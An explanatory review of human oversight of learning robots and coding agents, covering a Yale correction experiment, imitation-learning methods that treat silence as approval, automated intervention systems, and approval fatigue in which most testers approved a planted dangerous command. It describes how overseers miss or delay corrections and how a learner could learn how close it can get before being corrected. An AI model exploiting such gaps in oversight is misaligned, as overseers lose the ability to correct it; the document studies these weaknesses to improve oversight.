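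The researchers expected trust to make people less careful with the competent robot. They made three predictions, all of which failed: that people would correct the competent robot later, that they would miss more of its failures, and that they would make more unnecessary corrections to the incompetent robot.

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures in 64 trials | 16 | 48 |
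| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Path remaining at first correction, legible motion | 16% | 4% |
| Path remaining at first correction, predictable motion | 14% | 5% |

When motion was legible or predictable, people also corrected the competent robot for smaller deviations. The mismatch between where it seemed to be going and the correct goal was more than a third smaller when they stepped in than it was with the incompetent robot. With illegible motion, the researchers report no such difference in timing or deviation, perhaps because people couldn't tell early enough where the arm was going.

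The unnecessary corrections of the competent robot probably came from a minority of participants. The correction rate averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, which means many people must have made few or none while some made a lot.

### A lower threshold for the better robot

People corrected 97% of the competent robot's failures and 89% of the incompetent robot's. They also wrongly corrected 10% of the competent robot's successes and 2% of the incompetent robot's. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of about 3.2 for the competent robot and 3.3 for the incompetent one, where d′ measures how well people told failures from successes. This suggests that both groups were about equally good at telling them apart, but people supervising the competent robot were more willing to step in.

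This is the reverse of the prevalence effect, in which people require more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, someone whose robot fails in 25% of trials should require nine times as much evidence before correcting it as someone whose robot fails in 75%. Under the assumptions used to calculate d′, participants with the more reliable robot seem to have required only about a tenth as much evidence as those with the less reliable one.

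The researchers' explanation is that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign that it may fall short. They give an incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt and wait until it is clearly about to fail. Waiting can cause misses. If people usually stepped in with only 4% or 5% of the path left, they may sometimes have decided to act just after the robot released the block. The Swedish drivers who waited for their car to avoid an obstacle made a similar mistake, but did so because they trusted the car.

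People may also have widened their idea of an error as real failures became rarer, as in Levari's experiments on prevalence-induced concept change, though this experiment didn't test that. Someone who rarely sees the robot choose the wrong hole may start to object to a slightly odd approach to the right one. This would explain both the unnecessary corrections and the smaller deviations. But if people's idea of an error had widened gradually, unnecessary corrections should have become more common over the session, and they didn't. The rate for the competent robot was 9.8% over all 64 trials and 9.1% over the last 32. Participants could also usually see whether the block went in, which would have helped them keep a stable idea of what counted as a failure.

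People with the incompetent robot may also have let some failures go to save effort. Based on the published rates, they had to push the arm about 43 times in an hour, compared with about 20 for the others. Growing tiredness is a less likely explanation, because people missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second.

### Figures that do not fit together

The researchers also report a false omission rate, which they define as the share of uncorrected trials in which the robot was going to fail. They report 7.1% for the competent robot and 4.1% for the incompetent one, so a developer who treats the absence of a correction as approval would be wrong more often with the competent robot.

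But these figures don't follow from the other published rates. For one participant with 64 trials:

- The competent robot has 16 planned failures, of which the participant misses 2.8%, or 0.45. The participant leaves alone 90.2% of its 48 successes, or 43.3. The false omission rate is 0.45 / (0.45 + 43.3), or about 1%.
- The incompetent robot has 48 planned failures, of which the participant misses 11.3%, or 5.4. The participant leaves alone 98% of its 16 successes, or 15.7. The false omission rate is 5.4 / (5.4 + 15.7), or about 26%.

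Averaging each participant's missed correction rate would change these numbers a little but can't explain the gap. Given how much the rate varied between people, the average for the incompetent robot could not be below about 20%.

The reported figures do fit if the two robots' failure rates are swapped, so that the group labelled "competent" had 48 failures and the group labelled "incompetent" had 16. The swapped rates also fit the results of the researchers' repeat analysis, which left out the first few trials.

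| False omission rate (competent / incompetent, as labelled) | Reported | Calculated from the other rates | Calculated with failure rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 7.1% / 4.1% | 1.0% / 26% | 8.5% / 3.7% |
| Without the first 16 | 3.9% / 3.1% | 0.5% / 21% | 4.0% / 2.9% |
| Without the first 32 | 2.5% / 3.1% | 0.3% / 20% | 2.6% / 2.7% |

One explanation is that the labels "competent" and "incompetent" were reversed in this part of the analysis. If so, people missed 11.3% of the competent robot's failures and 2.8% of the incompetent robot's, which is consistent with the researchers' prediction and with most monitoring research.

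Swapping the rates doesn't fully reconcile the figures, however. Elsewhere, the researchers count 539 corrections of the competent robot and 1,411 of the incompetent one. The published rates would produce about 608 and 1,287, and the swapped rates about 455 and 1,447. The swapped rates are somewhat closer, but neither pair matches. Only the raw data can show which robot's failures people missed more often, and until someone checks them, the finding is weak evidence in either direction.

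The timing results are probably more reliable, because they seem to come from the same 1,950 corrections as those counts, in which the incompetent robot was corrected far more often, as expected. But the researchers treated all 1,950 as independent although they came from only 60 people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The averages also mix necessary and unnecessary corrections. If the published rates are right, nearly a quarter of the corrections to the competent robot were unnecessary, compared with about 1% for the incompetent one. So people may have corrected the competent robot's real failures no earlier than the incompetent robot's.

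The researchers advise developers to be more cautious about reading silence as approval when the robot is highly competent, based on the reported false omission rates. If the labels and the other rates are right, an uncorrected trial would have been a success 99% of the time with the competent robot and 74% of the time with the incompetent one. If the labels are reversed, the figures would be about 96% and 91%. But in both cases, silence is a safer sign of success with the competent robot.

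A weaker version of the advice could still hold if the labels are reversed. When nobody corrected the robot, the chance of failure would then fall from 25% to 4% for the competent robot and from 75% to 9% for the incompetent one. The odds of failure would fall by less for the competent robot, so a developer would learn less from the lack of a correction in its case. However, even by the researchers' own figures, the difference between the robots was no longer significant once they left out the first four trials.

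They also argue that a missed correction does more damage to training than an unnecessary one, because it makes a failure look like correct behaviour. An unnecessary correction usually still brings the block to the right hole. Their argument is reasonable for this task, where there is one right hole and people mostly guide the arm to it. It is less clearly right for driving or writing, where an unnecessary correction may replace a good action with a worse one.

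### How far the result reaches

Even if the published rates are right, we can learn little from them about very reliable systems, because the better robot failed in one trial out of four. That is about one failure every four minutes in a one-hour session. No participant watched a machine that fails once a day or had weeks of good experience with one.

The failures were about as frequent as those of the more reliable computer in Parasuraman and colleagues' gauge experiments. People in those experiments monitored poorly when they had other tasks but well when the gauges were their only task. The Yale participants had only the robot to watch, so their high catch rates are consistent with that result.

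Participants also had unusually good reasons to pay attention, because they expected more money for more successes and thought the robot would learn from them. Most people who supervise a machine at work get no bonus for each error they catch, and may never see the machine improve. Participants were also still attentive at the end of the hour. In the last 32 trials, according to the published rates, they missed only 0.8% of the competent robot's failures and 8.2% of the incompetent robot's.

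Despite these limits, the experiment shows that people can remain good overseers of a machine that is right more often than not, at least for an hour with no other task. People caught at least 88% of each robot's mistakes, regardless of which way round the labels belong.

### Feedback that depends on how the learner usually behaves

The idea that people judge a learner against its usual behaviour predates the Yale experiment. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route without stepping on green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

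The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so any difference in feedback on its first step had to come from what the participant had seen or heard before.

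People gave a mediocre step an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. They rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. This partly supports the high-expectations account, since people were stricter with alright and good dogs than with bad ones. But they punished a good dog that got worse no more harshly than an alright dog that stayed the same, and the difference between those two groups was not significant.

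MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from *s* onward. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than the learner's usual behaviour.

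Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and a person gives feedback based on each action's advantage. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5, so the person praises it. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5, so the person criticizes it. The best action now has an advantage close to zero, so the person stops praising it even though it is still right.

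If a success by the Yale robots counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a failure is 0.75 below the competent robot's average but only 0.25 below the incompetent robot's. People who judge a robot against its own average should object more strongly when the competent robot fails, which would explain why they missed fewer of its failures. The formula doesn't explain the unnecessary corrections, because a success is above average for both robots.

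If people stop praising good behaviour once it is normal, a learning algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed score for each action may lower the value it assigns to that behaviour and unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues give an example with a robot trained by an earlier method called TAMER. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour, and leaves that behaviour unchanged when people give no feedback. They used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to neural networks.

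### When people stop giving feedback

People who judge a learner by comparison may also give it less feedback as it improves. In *Cobot*, an early example, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, reward or punish a chat program for actions such as starting a word game or introducing two people. Over five months in 2000, 254 users gave feedback 3,171 times.

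The program learned the preferences of its most dedicated trainers, but the average reward it received went down. In the clearest case, a user gave feedback 594 times and strongly preferred one kind of word game. The program learned to choose that kind of game for this user 99% of the time, but the user gave feedback less and less often. Isbell and colleagues explain that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding the program or to punish an occasional mistake. They also mention that users get bored, so satisfaction may be only part of the reason.

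In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), people taught a robot that gave them feedback on how the teaching was going. After the first round of positive feedback, 54% of people in one group and 47% in another increased their teaching. By the fifth round, those shares had fallen to 29% and 27%. People may have concluded that the robot had learned enough, but fatigue would produce the same pattern. MacGlashan and colleagues make this point about earlier studies of declining feedback.

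Cobot's users let occasional mistakes pass, while the Yale participants, if the published rates are right, became stricter. The stakes may explain the difference. An unwanted word game does almost no harm, and Cobot's users had come to talk to each other. The Yale participants had a single task and thought every failed trial could cost them money. People may judge a good learner's mistakes more harshly but still not bother to correct them when the mistakes are minor and people have something else to do.

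### More recent evidence

No independent team seems to have repeated the Yale experiment. The 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues uses data from the same project, with 120 participants and 3,585 corrections, to predict when people step in, but it does not repeat the comparison between competent and incompetent robots. Its summary of the earlier results includes the finding that people corrected the competent robot earlier and sometimes unnecessarily, but omits the finding about missed failures.

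Most corrections came late. Only 6.5% of the data involved a first correction in the first 70% of the robot's path, and many people waited until the end. A model that used seven features of the robot's motion predicted corrections better than one that used only the efficiency of its path. Removing the distance to the goal from the seven features improved most of the predictions, which suggests that people responded more to how the arm was moving than to how far it had to go.

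*Q-OIL* (2026) measured whether human corrections improved on the robot's own actions. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, judged by an estimate of how well the task could go after each action. Even experienced people who are paying attention can therefore replace a robot's action with a worse one. The experiment does not show whether this happens more often as the robot improves, although a better robot leaves less room for a correction to help.

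Someone with access to the larger Yale dataset could answer the question about missed failures fairly easily by counting, for each robot, the planned failures that people left uncorrected.

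## Training a policy on late and missing corrections

If people miss more of a competent robot's failures, more of those failures can end up in the training data. The harm depends on whether the learning algorithm ignores the periods without intervention or treats them as approval. Late corrections cause a separate problem, because they show the learner how to recover from mistakes but not how to avoid them.

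### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, a system copies an expert to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, records an expert doing the task and trains the policy to predict the expert's actions.

Experts make few mistakes, so recordings of them contain few examples of recovering from one. A car that copies a good driver almost perfectly will still eventually drift slightly to one side. Its predictions then get worse because the good driver was never in that position, and it drifts further.

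*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how mistakes can compound when a policy learns to imitate an expert. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If a mistake had no effect on later situations, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. Because mistakes do affect later situations, the expected number can be as high as T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

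Their solution, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the situations that the learner actually reaches:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy, sometimes mixing in the expert's actions, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat from step 2.

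After enough rounds, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate of the best possible policy on the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the excess cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for behavioural cloning.

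DAgger assumes that the expert can name the right action in every situation the learner reaches. But it does not rely on the expert to notice errors, because the expert labels every situation, good or bad. This also means there are no missing corrections to mistake for approval.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

People find this kind of labelling difficult. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that a driver gets no feedback if the car never carries out their steering. If control switches at random between the driver and the policy, the car seems to respond with a delay, and the driver may overcorrect.

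In HG-DAgger, a human-gated version of DAgger, the learner drives until a person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. HG-DAgger adds only the person's actions during these recoveries to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked cars about 30 metres apart. All the policies started from 10,000 labelled actions and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger's policies left the road and collided less often than those trained with DAgger or behavioural cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner took control for a larger share of the time. The researchers suspect the person's labels had got worse.

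HG-DAgger's last round produced fewer than 2,000 labels because the car had learned to avoid unsafe situations without help. Kelly and colleagues warn in a footnote that the method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise danger and respond. It would have worked poorly with the Swedish drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it.

Slow reactions could also distort the method's estimate of danger. HG-DAgger trains several neural networks and measures how much they disagree about what to do. It records the disagreement at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these records to set a threshold for risk. The researchers chose the last quarter because those takeovers involve a policy close to the finished one. But by then the person has been watching the longest and has recently seen the fewest errors. If this has made the person slower, the car will be further into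 unfamiliar situations at each takeover, the disagreement will be higher, and the threshold will be too high. The paper does not test for this.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) also uses the timing of takeovers. People supervising a robot arm tend to step in as it struggles to enter a difficult part of the task and hand back control once it is through. The method therefore treats takeovers as marking the difficult parts and reweights the training data accordingly. If the overseer misses a failure, the learner gets neither the demonstration nor the sign that this part was difficult.

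### Treating silence as approval

HG-DAgger discards everything the learner did on its own. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Expert Intervention Learning* that this doesn't teach the learner to avoid needing rescue. A policy could copy every recovery perfectly and still keep getting into situations that require intervention.

Their method, EIL, sorts the data into three groups:

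- It labels the learner's actions "good enough" if the expert let them pass.
- It labels the learner's last few actions before a takeover "bad".
- It treats the expert's actions during a takeover as examples to copy.

EIL then trains a score Q(s, a) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, where a higher score is worse. Good-enough actions should score at or below a threshold B, and bad actions should score above it. When the expert was in control, the expert's action should score lower than any alternative. The policy chooses the action with the lowest score.

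Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale model car, counting the last 15 steps (about three metres) before each takeover as bad. On a sharp corner, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 560 steps of data, while EIL needed 1,120. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved from side to side, with a steering jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for a human driver. So the steps where the overseer didn't intervene contained useful information, at least when the overseer was attentive.

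EIL assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves the good-enough region and never interferes while it is inside. To come close to this, the researchers told their human expert to be as consistent as possible. In simulations, they also varied how readily a computer expert stepped in. An overly passive expert taught the learner little because it gave neither corrections nor demonstrations. An overly eager one had to provide more examples because it kept the learner from making varied mistakes.

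In a third test, the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking scenes. Both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues take this as a sign of how a novice overseer might affect learning. A complacent overseer could be worse, because a complacent person mostly errs by letting bad actions pass, while the network erred in both directions.

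| Method | Use of silence | What the overseer must do |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | None, since the expert labels every situation | Name the right action, often without feeling its effect |
| HG-DAgger | Ignores it | Notice danger and take over in time |
| EIL | Treats it as approval, except just before a takeover | Take over promptly whenever behaviour is bad, and only then |

### When most instances of an error go uncorrected

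Suppose a delivery robot passes too close to a wall ten times, and its overseer corrects it three times. EIL labels the manoeuvre bad in the three corrected cases and good enough in the other seven. In its simplest form, EIL's objective counts how many labels a score contradicts. Scoring the manoeuvre as good contradicts three labels, while scoring it as bad contradicts seven, so the learner minimises this count by continuing to pass too close to the wall.

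More generally, if an error occurs *n* times and the catch rate is *h*, the learner receives *hn* corrections and (1 − *h*)*n* approvals, so approvals outnumber corrections whenever *h* is below one half. In that case, collecting more data doesn't help, because it strengthens the evidence for the wrong conclusion. With a catch rate of 0.3, for example, the learner gets 300 corrections and 700 approvals from 1,000 instances.

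This calculation assumes that all labels count equally and that the learner can't tell the corrected instances from the others. But the overseer may have caught the three closest passes. The learner might then stop making those but keep making the other seven, and so learn how close it can get before the overseer objects.

Silence can be misleading in this way even if it almost always follows a correct action. In the earlier example with a 1% error rate and a 30% catch rate, 99.3% of the uncorrected actions were right. A developer who checked a random sample of them would probably conclude that silence was a safe sign of approval. But treating silence as approval would mislabel seven in ten of the errors.

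The overall catch rate can also hide the problem, because the catch rate for each kind of error is what matters. If an overseer catches nine of ten obvious errors and two of ten subtle ones, the overall rate is 55%, but the overseer has approved eight of the ten subtle errors.

Like DAgger, EIL trains on all rounds together, and the older data gives some protection against missed corrections. If the overseer caught 80 of 100 instances of an error in an early round and three of ten in a later one, the learner has 83 corrections and 27 approvals, so corrections are still the majority. An error that first appears after the robot has become reliable has no earlier corrections to outweigh the misses. HG-DAgger avoids the problem of approvals outnumbering corrections because it ignores the times when the overseer didn't intervene, but it also learns nothing from the errors the overseer missed.

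Late corrections can mislead EIL in a similar way. Suppose a robot begins to drift at step 100. If the overseer takes over at step 110, EIL labels steps 95 to 109 as bad, which includes the start of the drift. If the overseer waits until step 130, EIL labels steps 115 to 129 as bad and steps 100 to 114 as good enough, even though those earlier steps caused the problem. HG-DAgger doesn't label the start of the drift as good enough, but it teaches the policy only the sharp swerve at step 130, not the gentle steering that would have been enough at step 100.

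### Telling the learner how late a correction was

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, address this by recording how late each correction came. They assume that an overseer adds up the learner's errors over a recent window of *w* steps and intervenes when the total exceeds a threshold α:

Σ c\*(s, a) over the last *w* steps > α

c\*(s, a) is how bad the overseer considers action *a* in situation *s*. The threshold α is low for an attentive overseer, who steps in after small errors, and high for a distracted or trusting one, who waits until more errors have built up. A sudden, serious error can exceed even a high threshold at once.

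The learner can't observe c\*, so it estimates a cost function of its own:

1. After an intervention, the overseer rates how far things had gone. Level 1 is a minor mistake. Level 2 is a significant one, such as a mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps. At level 3, the run will fail without immediate action. At level 4, the car has already crashed or the overseer can't save it.
2. The algorithm compares pairs of trajectory segments, each *w* steps long. It ranks a segment that ended in an intervention as worse than one that did not, provided that the threshold for the first was at least as high as for the second.
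3. It trains the cost function to agree with these rankings. If two segments have total estimated costs A and B, the model gives a probability of e^A / (e^A + e^B) that the first is worse.
4. It adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the cost function to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. This keeps the estimated costs realistic.
5. It trains the policy to copy the expert where the expert was in control and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

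The condition in step 2 limits what the learner can infer from silence. Suppose the overseer intervened with a threshold of 3 in one segment and stayed silent with a threshold of 2 in another. The first segment's cost was above 3 and the second's was at most 2, so the first was worse. But if the overseer intervened with a threshold of 1 and stayed silent with a threshold of 3, the silent segment may have been worse, so the algorithm does not rank them. Silence from an inattentive overseer therefore counts for less than silence from an attentive one, a distinction EIL does not make.

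This requires knowing the overseer's threshold both when they intervene and when they don't. Zhu and colleagues describe asking people for a rating only after an intervention, and someone who never noticed an error can't say how inattentive they were. The researchers also assume, without testing it, that people generally know in hindsight how late they intervened.

They compared the methods using human overseers in a simple driving simulator. A run ended if the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

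| Share of runs terminated | Zhu and colleagues' method | HG-DAgger | EIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Roundabout | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Intersection | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

On the highway, EIL's policy drove faster than the other methods and failed every time. Zhu and colleagues explain that when corrections come late, EIL treats too many dangerous situations as acceptable and becomes overly optimistic. Spencer and colleagues had expected that a badly chosen window before takeovers would gradually reduce EIL's performance to about HG-DAgger's level. On the highway EIL did worse than HG-DAgger, even though Zhu and colleagues tried windows of both 5 and 30 steps. In the other two environments, EIL terminated slightly less often than HG-DAgger, by about one standard deviation or less. Treating the absence of a correction as approval can therefore fail badly when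 corrections are late, though it is not always harmful.

The new method's advantage was also much larger on the highway, where the researchers collected more than 2,200 interventions, compared with about 800 at the roundabout and 1,000 at the intersection. They suggest that the additional data helped.

They then removed or replaced parts of the method to see which mattered on the highway. In the noisy-label version, they replaced participants' own ratings with the threshold that participants had been told to aim for. The termination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58, so accurate ratings help, but that is still well below HG-DAgger's 0.85, so rough ratings are better than none. Leaving out the additional runs that nobody had supervised raised the rate from 0.34 to 0.50.

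Removing step 4, the training on altered expert actions, raised the rate to 0.99. But using that step without any delay information gave a rate of 0.84, about the same as HG-DAgger. The method seems to need both comparisons between segments and realistic costs.

A separate experiment isolated the effect of delay on HG-DAgger. The learner controlled a simulated humanoid body, which is too difficult for people, so a computer program acted as the expert and decided when to intervene. With equal-sized datasets, HG-DAgger's reward was 4165 with low delays, 3714 with average delays and 3343 with high delays. The same expert supplied all the corrections, so the drop of about 20% probably comes from their timing. The new method reached 3863 on the high-delay data, recovering more than half of the loss.

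These experiments show that late corrections make worse training data, but they don't show that a more reliable policy makes overseers later. The researchers built the rising delay into the protocol by raising the target threshold after a fixed number of interventions, to imitate an overseer who was coming to trust the policy. Some delays also occurred naturally, when people failed to react in time, waited to see whether the car would recover, or took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues do not report whether these delays became more common as the policy improved. The monitoring and driving experiments provide mixed evidence on whether overseers respond later as a system becomes more reliable.

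### Corrections that are no better than the robot's action

HG-DAgger, EIL and the method of Zhu and colleagues all treat the person's actions after a takeover as good examples. *Q-OIL*, from November 2026, casts doubt on this, because its eight overseers chose a better action than the robot in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The overseers were in control for about 40,000 of roughly 200,000 steps. For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and used it to estimate how many steps the robot would need to reach the goal after any given action.

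On average, a human action during a takeover left the robot needing 3.16 times as many steps as the best action would have. In ordinary demonstrations, where people did the whole task themselves, the figure was 1.91. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it was when the person stepped in.

People may do worse during takeovers partly because they start from an awkward position that they did not choose. The figures may also understate the quality of the corrections. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the reference policy has learned to grasp it from the right. Both approaches can work, but the person's actions would look like detours. Even so, a learner that copies both may end up with an inconsistent mixture.

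*Q-OIL* also reports that people tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. Its individual actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times. This pattern fits the assumption that overseers respond to errors accumulated over a window better than EIL's assumption that they respond as soon as behaviour becomes bad. It also suggests that even attentive overseers will usually be somewhat late, because a stall has to last for a while before anyone can see it.

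Takeovers remained hard to predict, however. On new data, a model based on stalled progress identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right.

*Q-OIL*, the researchers' own learning method, treats corrections as hints about what to try and gives the learner a small bonus for each step under human control. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a bonus also raises the value of the actions that led to it, so the robot could learn to value the mistakes that made the person step in. To prevent this, *Q-OIL* keeps two estimates of how good each action is. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other excludes it and is used to value future situations, so the bonus doesn't raise the value of actions before a takeover. When the researchers merged the two estimates in simulation, larger bonuses made the robot perform worse.

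The quality of the corrections determined how much this approach helped. HG-DAgger was competitive when the simulated corrections were perfect, but *Q-OIL* had a clear advantage when they were poorer. On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, *Q-OIL* succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while a similar method without the bonus never succeeded. But the robot also received a reward whenever it completed a task, so it could learn when a correction had been poor. An assistant that drafts emails or medical notes often has no such signal.

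### Letting software choose when to ask

Some researchers have tried to stop relying on the overseer to notice problems. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, object that human-gated learning requires a person to watch constantly and react quickly, possibly for a very long time. Their system learns to distinguish the robot's behaviour from an expert's. If the behaviour looks unlike the expert's for a set number of consecutive steps, the robot stops and asks the person whether it is about to fail.

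The person's responses adjust the system's sensitivity. If the person says the alarm was false, the system requires one more suspicious step before the next alarm. If the person has to stop the robot because the system missed a failure, it requires three fewer suspicious steps.

This adjustment could go wrong if the person stops watching. The robot stops and waits for an answer after every alarm, so the person always sees the false ones, but a missed failure is recorded only if the person notices it. Someone who relied on the alarms would report most of the false ones and few of the missed failures, so the system would become less and less sensitive. Ablett and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, which is the problem of silence again, except that here it affects the training of the alarm.

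Software can be late too. In the three test tasks, the researchers expected the system's predictions to be right more than half the time only if it waited for at least 30, 35 or 50 suspicious steps. The tasks lasted only 70, 70 and 80 steps.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the time spent switching control. If each switch takes as long as L actions, a person who takes over ten times for two actions each spends the time of 20L + 20 actions, since every takeover requires two switches. Taking over twice for ten actions each takes only 4L + 20.

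LazyDAgger predicts how much the robot's action would differ from the person's and requests help when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. It returns control to the robot only when the actual difference falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds prevents control from switching back and forth. On a real task of smoothing and folding fabric, LazyDAgger succeeded in eight of ten trials. SafeDAgger, an earlier method that uses the same criterion for requesting help and returning control, succeeded in two. Both of LazyDAgger's failures occurred because it did not request help when its action was far from the right one.

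More training may not fix such failures. LazyDAgger collects the person's actions only while the person is in control. If it wrongly predicts that it can handle a situation, it doesn't request help and so gets no data to correct the prediction.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, August 2026) compares the robot's camera images and planned movements with stored training trajectories. It transfers control to a person if two checks in a row find too little resemblance in either. While the person is in control, the policy keeps planning in the background, and it regains control once two plans in a row pass. Tang and Zhi set separate limits for transferring control to the person and for returning it to the policy, using successful demonstrations held out of training.

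Tang and Zhi trained robots on seven two-armed tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box. After two rounds of corrections, policies trained with automatic switching between human and robot control succeeded in 80.0% of attempts, compared with 68.6% when a person decided when to switch, though manual switching did slightly better on two tasks. Automatic switching also needed less human control, about 123 seconds per task instead of 180. Tang and Zhi suggest that people sometimes keep control after the robot has recovered, which adds examples of things it can already do.

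They also tested whether the software asked for help at the right time. In ten runs, they moved a box by five centimetres so that the robot would fail to grasp its lid. In another ten, everything was normal.

| Software | Failures followed by a handover | Normal runs with an unnecessary handover |
|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, which reacts to unfamiliar situations | 80% | 90% |

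This result is encouraging, but the test involved one task and essentially one kind of failure. A system that missed a quarter of such failures would still have about a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten. The researchers also had to adapt the two older methods to a different kind of policy, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. When the researchers removed the comparison of camera images from AutoIntervene, it missed every failure, so it may have trouble with failures that look normal on camera.

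These systems also work best when the robot can wait, because someone who has not been watching needs time to understand the situation, as the experiments on takeover requests showed. Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot can pause while it hands over control, and Ablett and colleagues limit their method to slow tasks, but neither condition holds for a car at 70 km/h.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lets software make most of the corrections as well. The system can steer the robot back towards a demonstrated path or run a programmed routine. It succeeded in 89.67% of attempts on five real tasks, with a human intervention rate of 0.77%. When a human operator provided the corrections, the success rate was 83.67% and the human intervention rate was 54.03%.

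Frequent help can make it hard to tell whether the policy has learned to do the task itself. Lin and colleagues withhold automated help for short periods and measure the robot's progress, then lengthen the periods if it does well several times in a row. Developers could withhold human help in the same way where mistakes are harmless, since a success rate that includes takeovers is a poor measure of what the robot can do alone.

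The person remains in this system as a safety backstop, but with an intervention rate below 1%, they get little practice and have few reasons to keep watching.

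## Approving the actions of coding agents

An AI coding agent can change files, run commands and install software while it works on a programming task. A car or robot usually keeps going unless its overseer steps in, but many coding agents stop and wait for permission. This should make oversight easier, because the person only has to judge the action in front of them and doesn't have to watch constantly or react within seconds. But in a test with more than a thousand people, most approved a clearly dangerous command.

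### Prompts, plans and automatic approval

A permission prompt asks the user to allow or reject one action, such as a command that deletes a folder. With plan approval, the agent first describes how it will do the whole task, and the user accepts or rejects the plan. With automatic approval, the agent acts without asking. Some users automatically approve every action, while others automatically approve only certain commands. Some products have a second AI system check each action and block dangerous ones.

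The AI company Anthropic originally set its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

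Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

### One dangerous command

The same announcement describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

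Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% for commands that appeared early in a session to about 5% for those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

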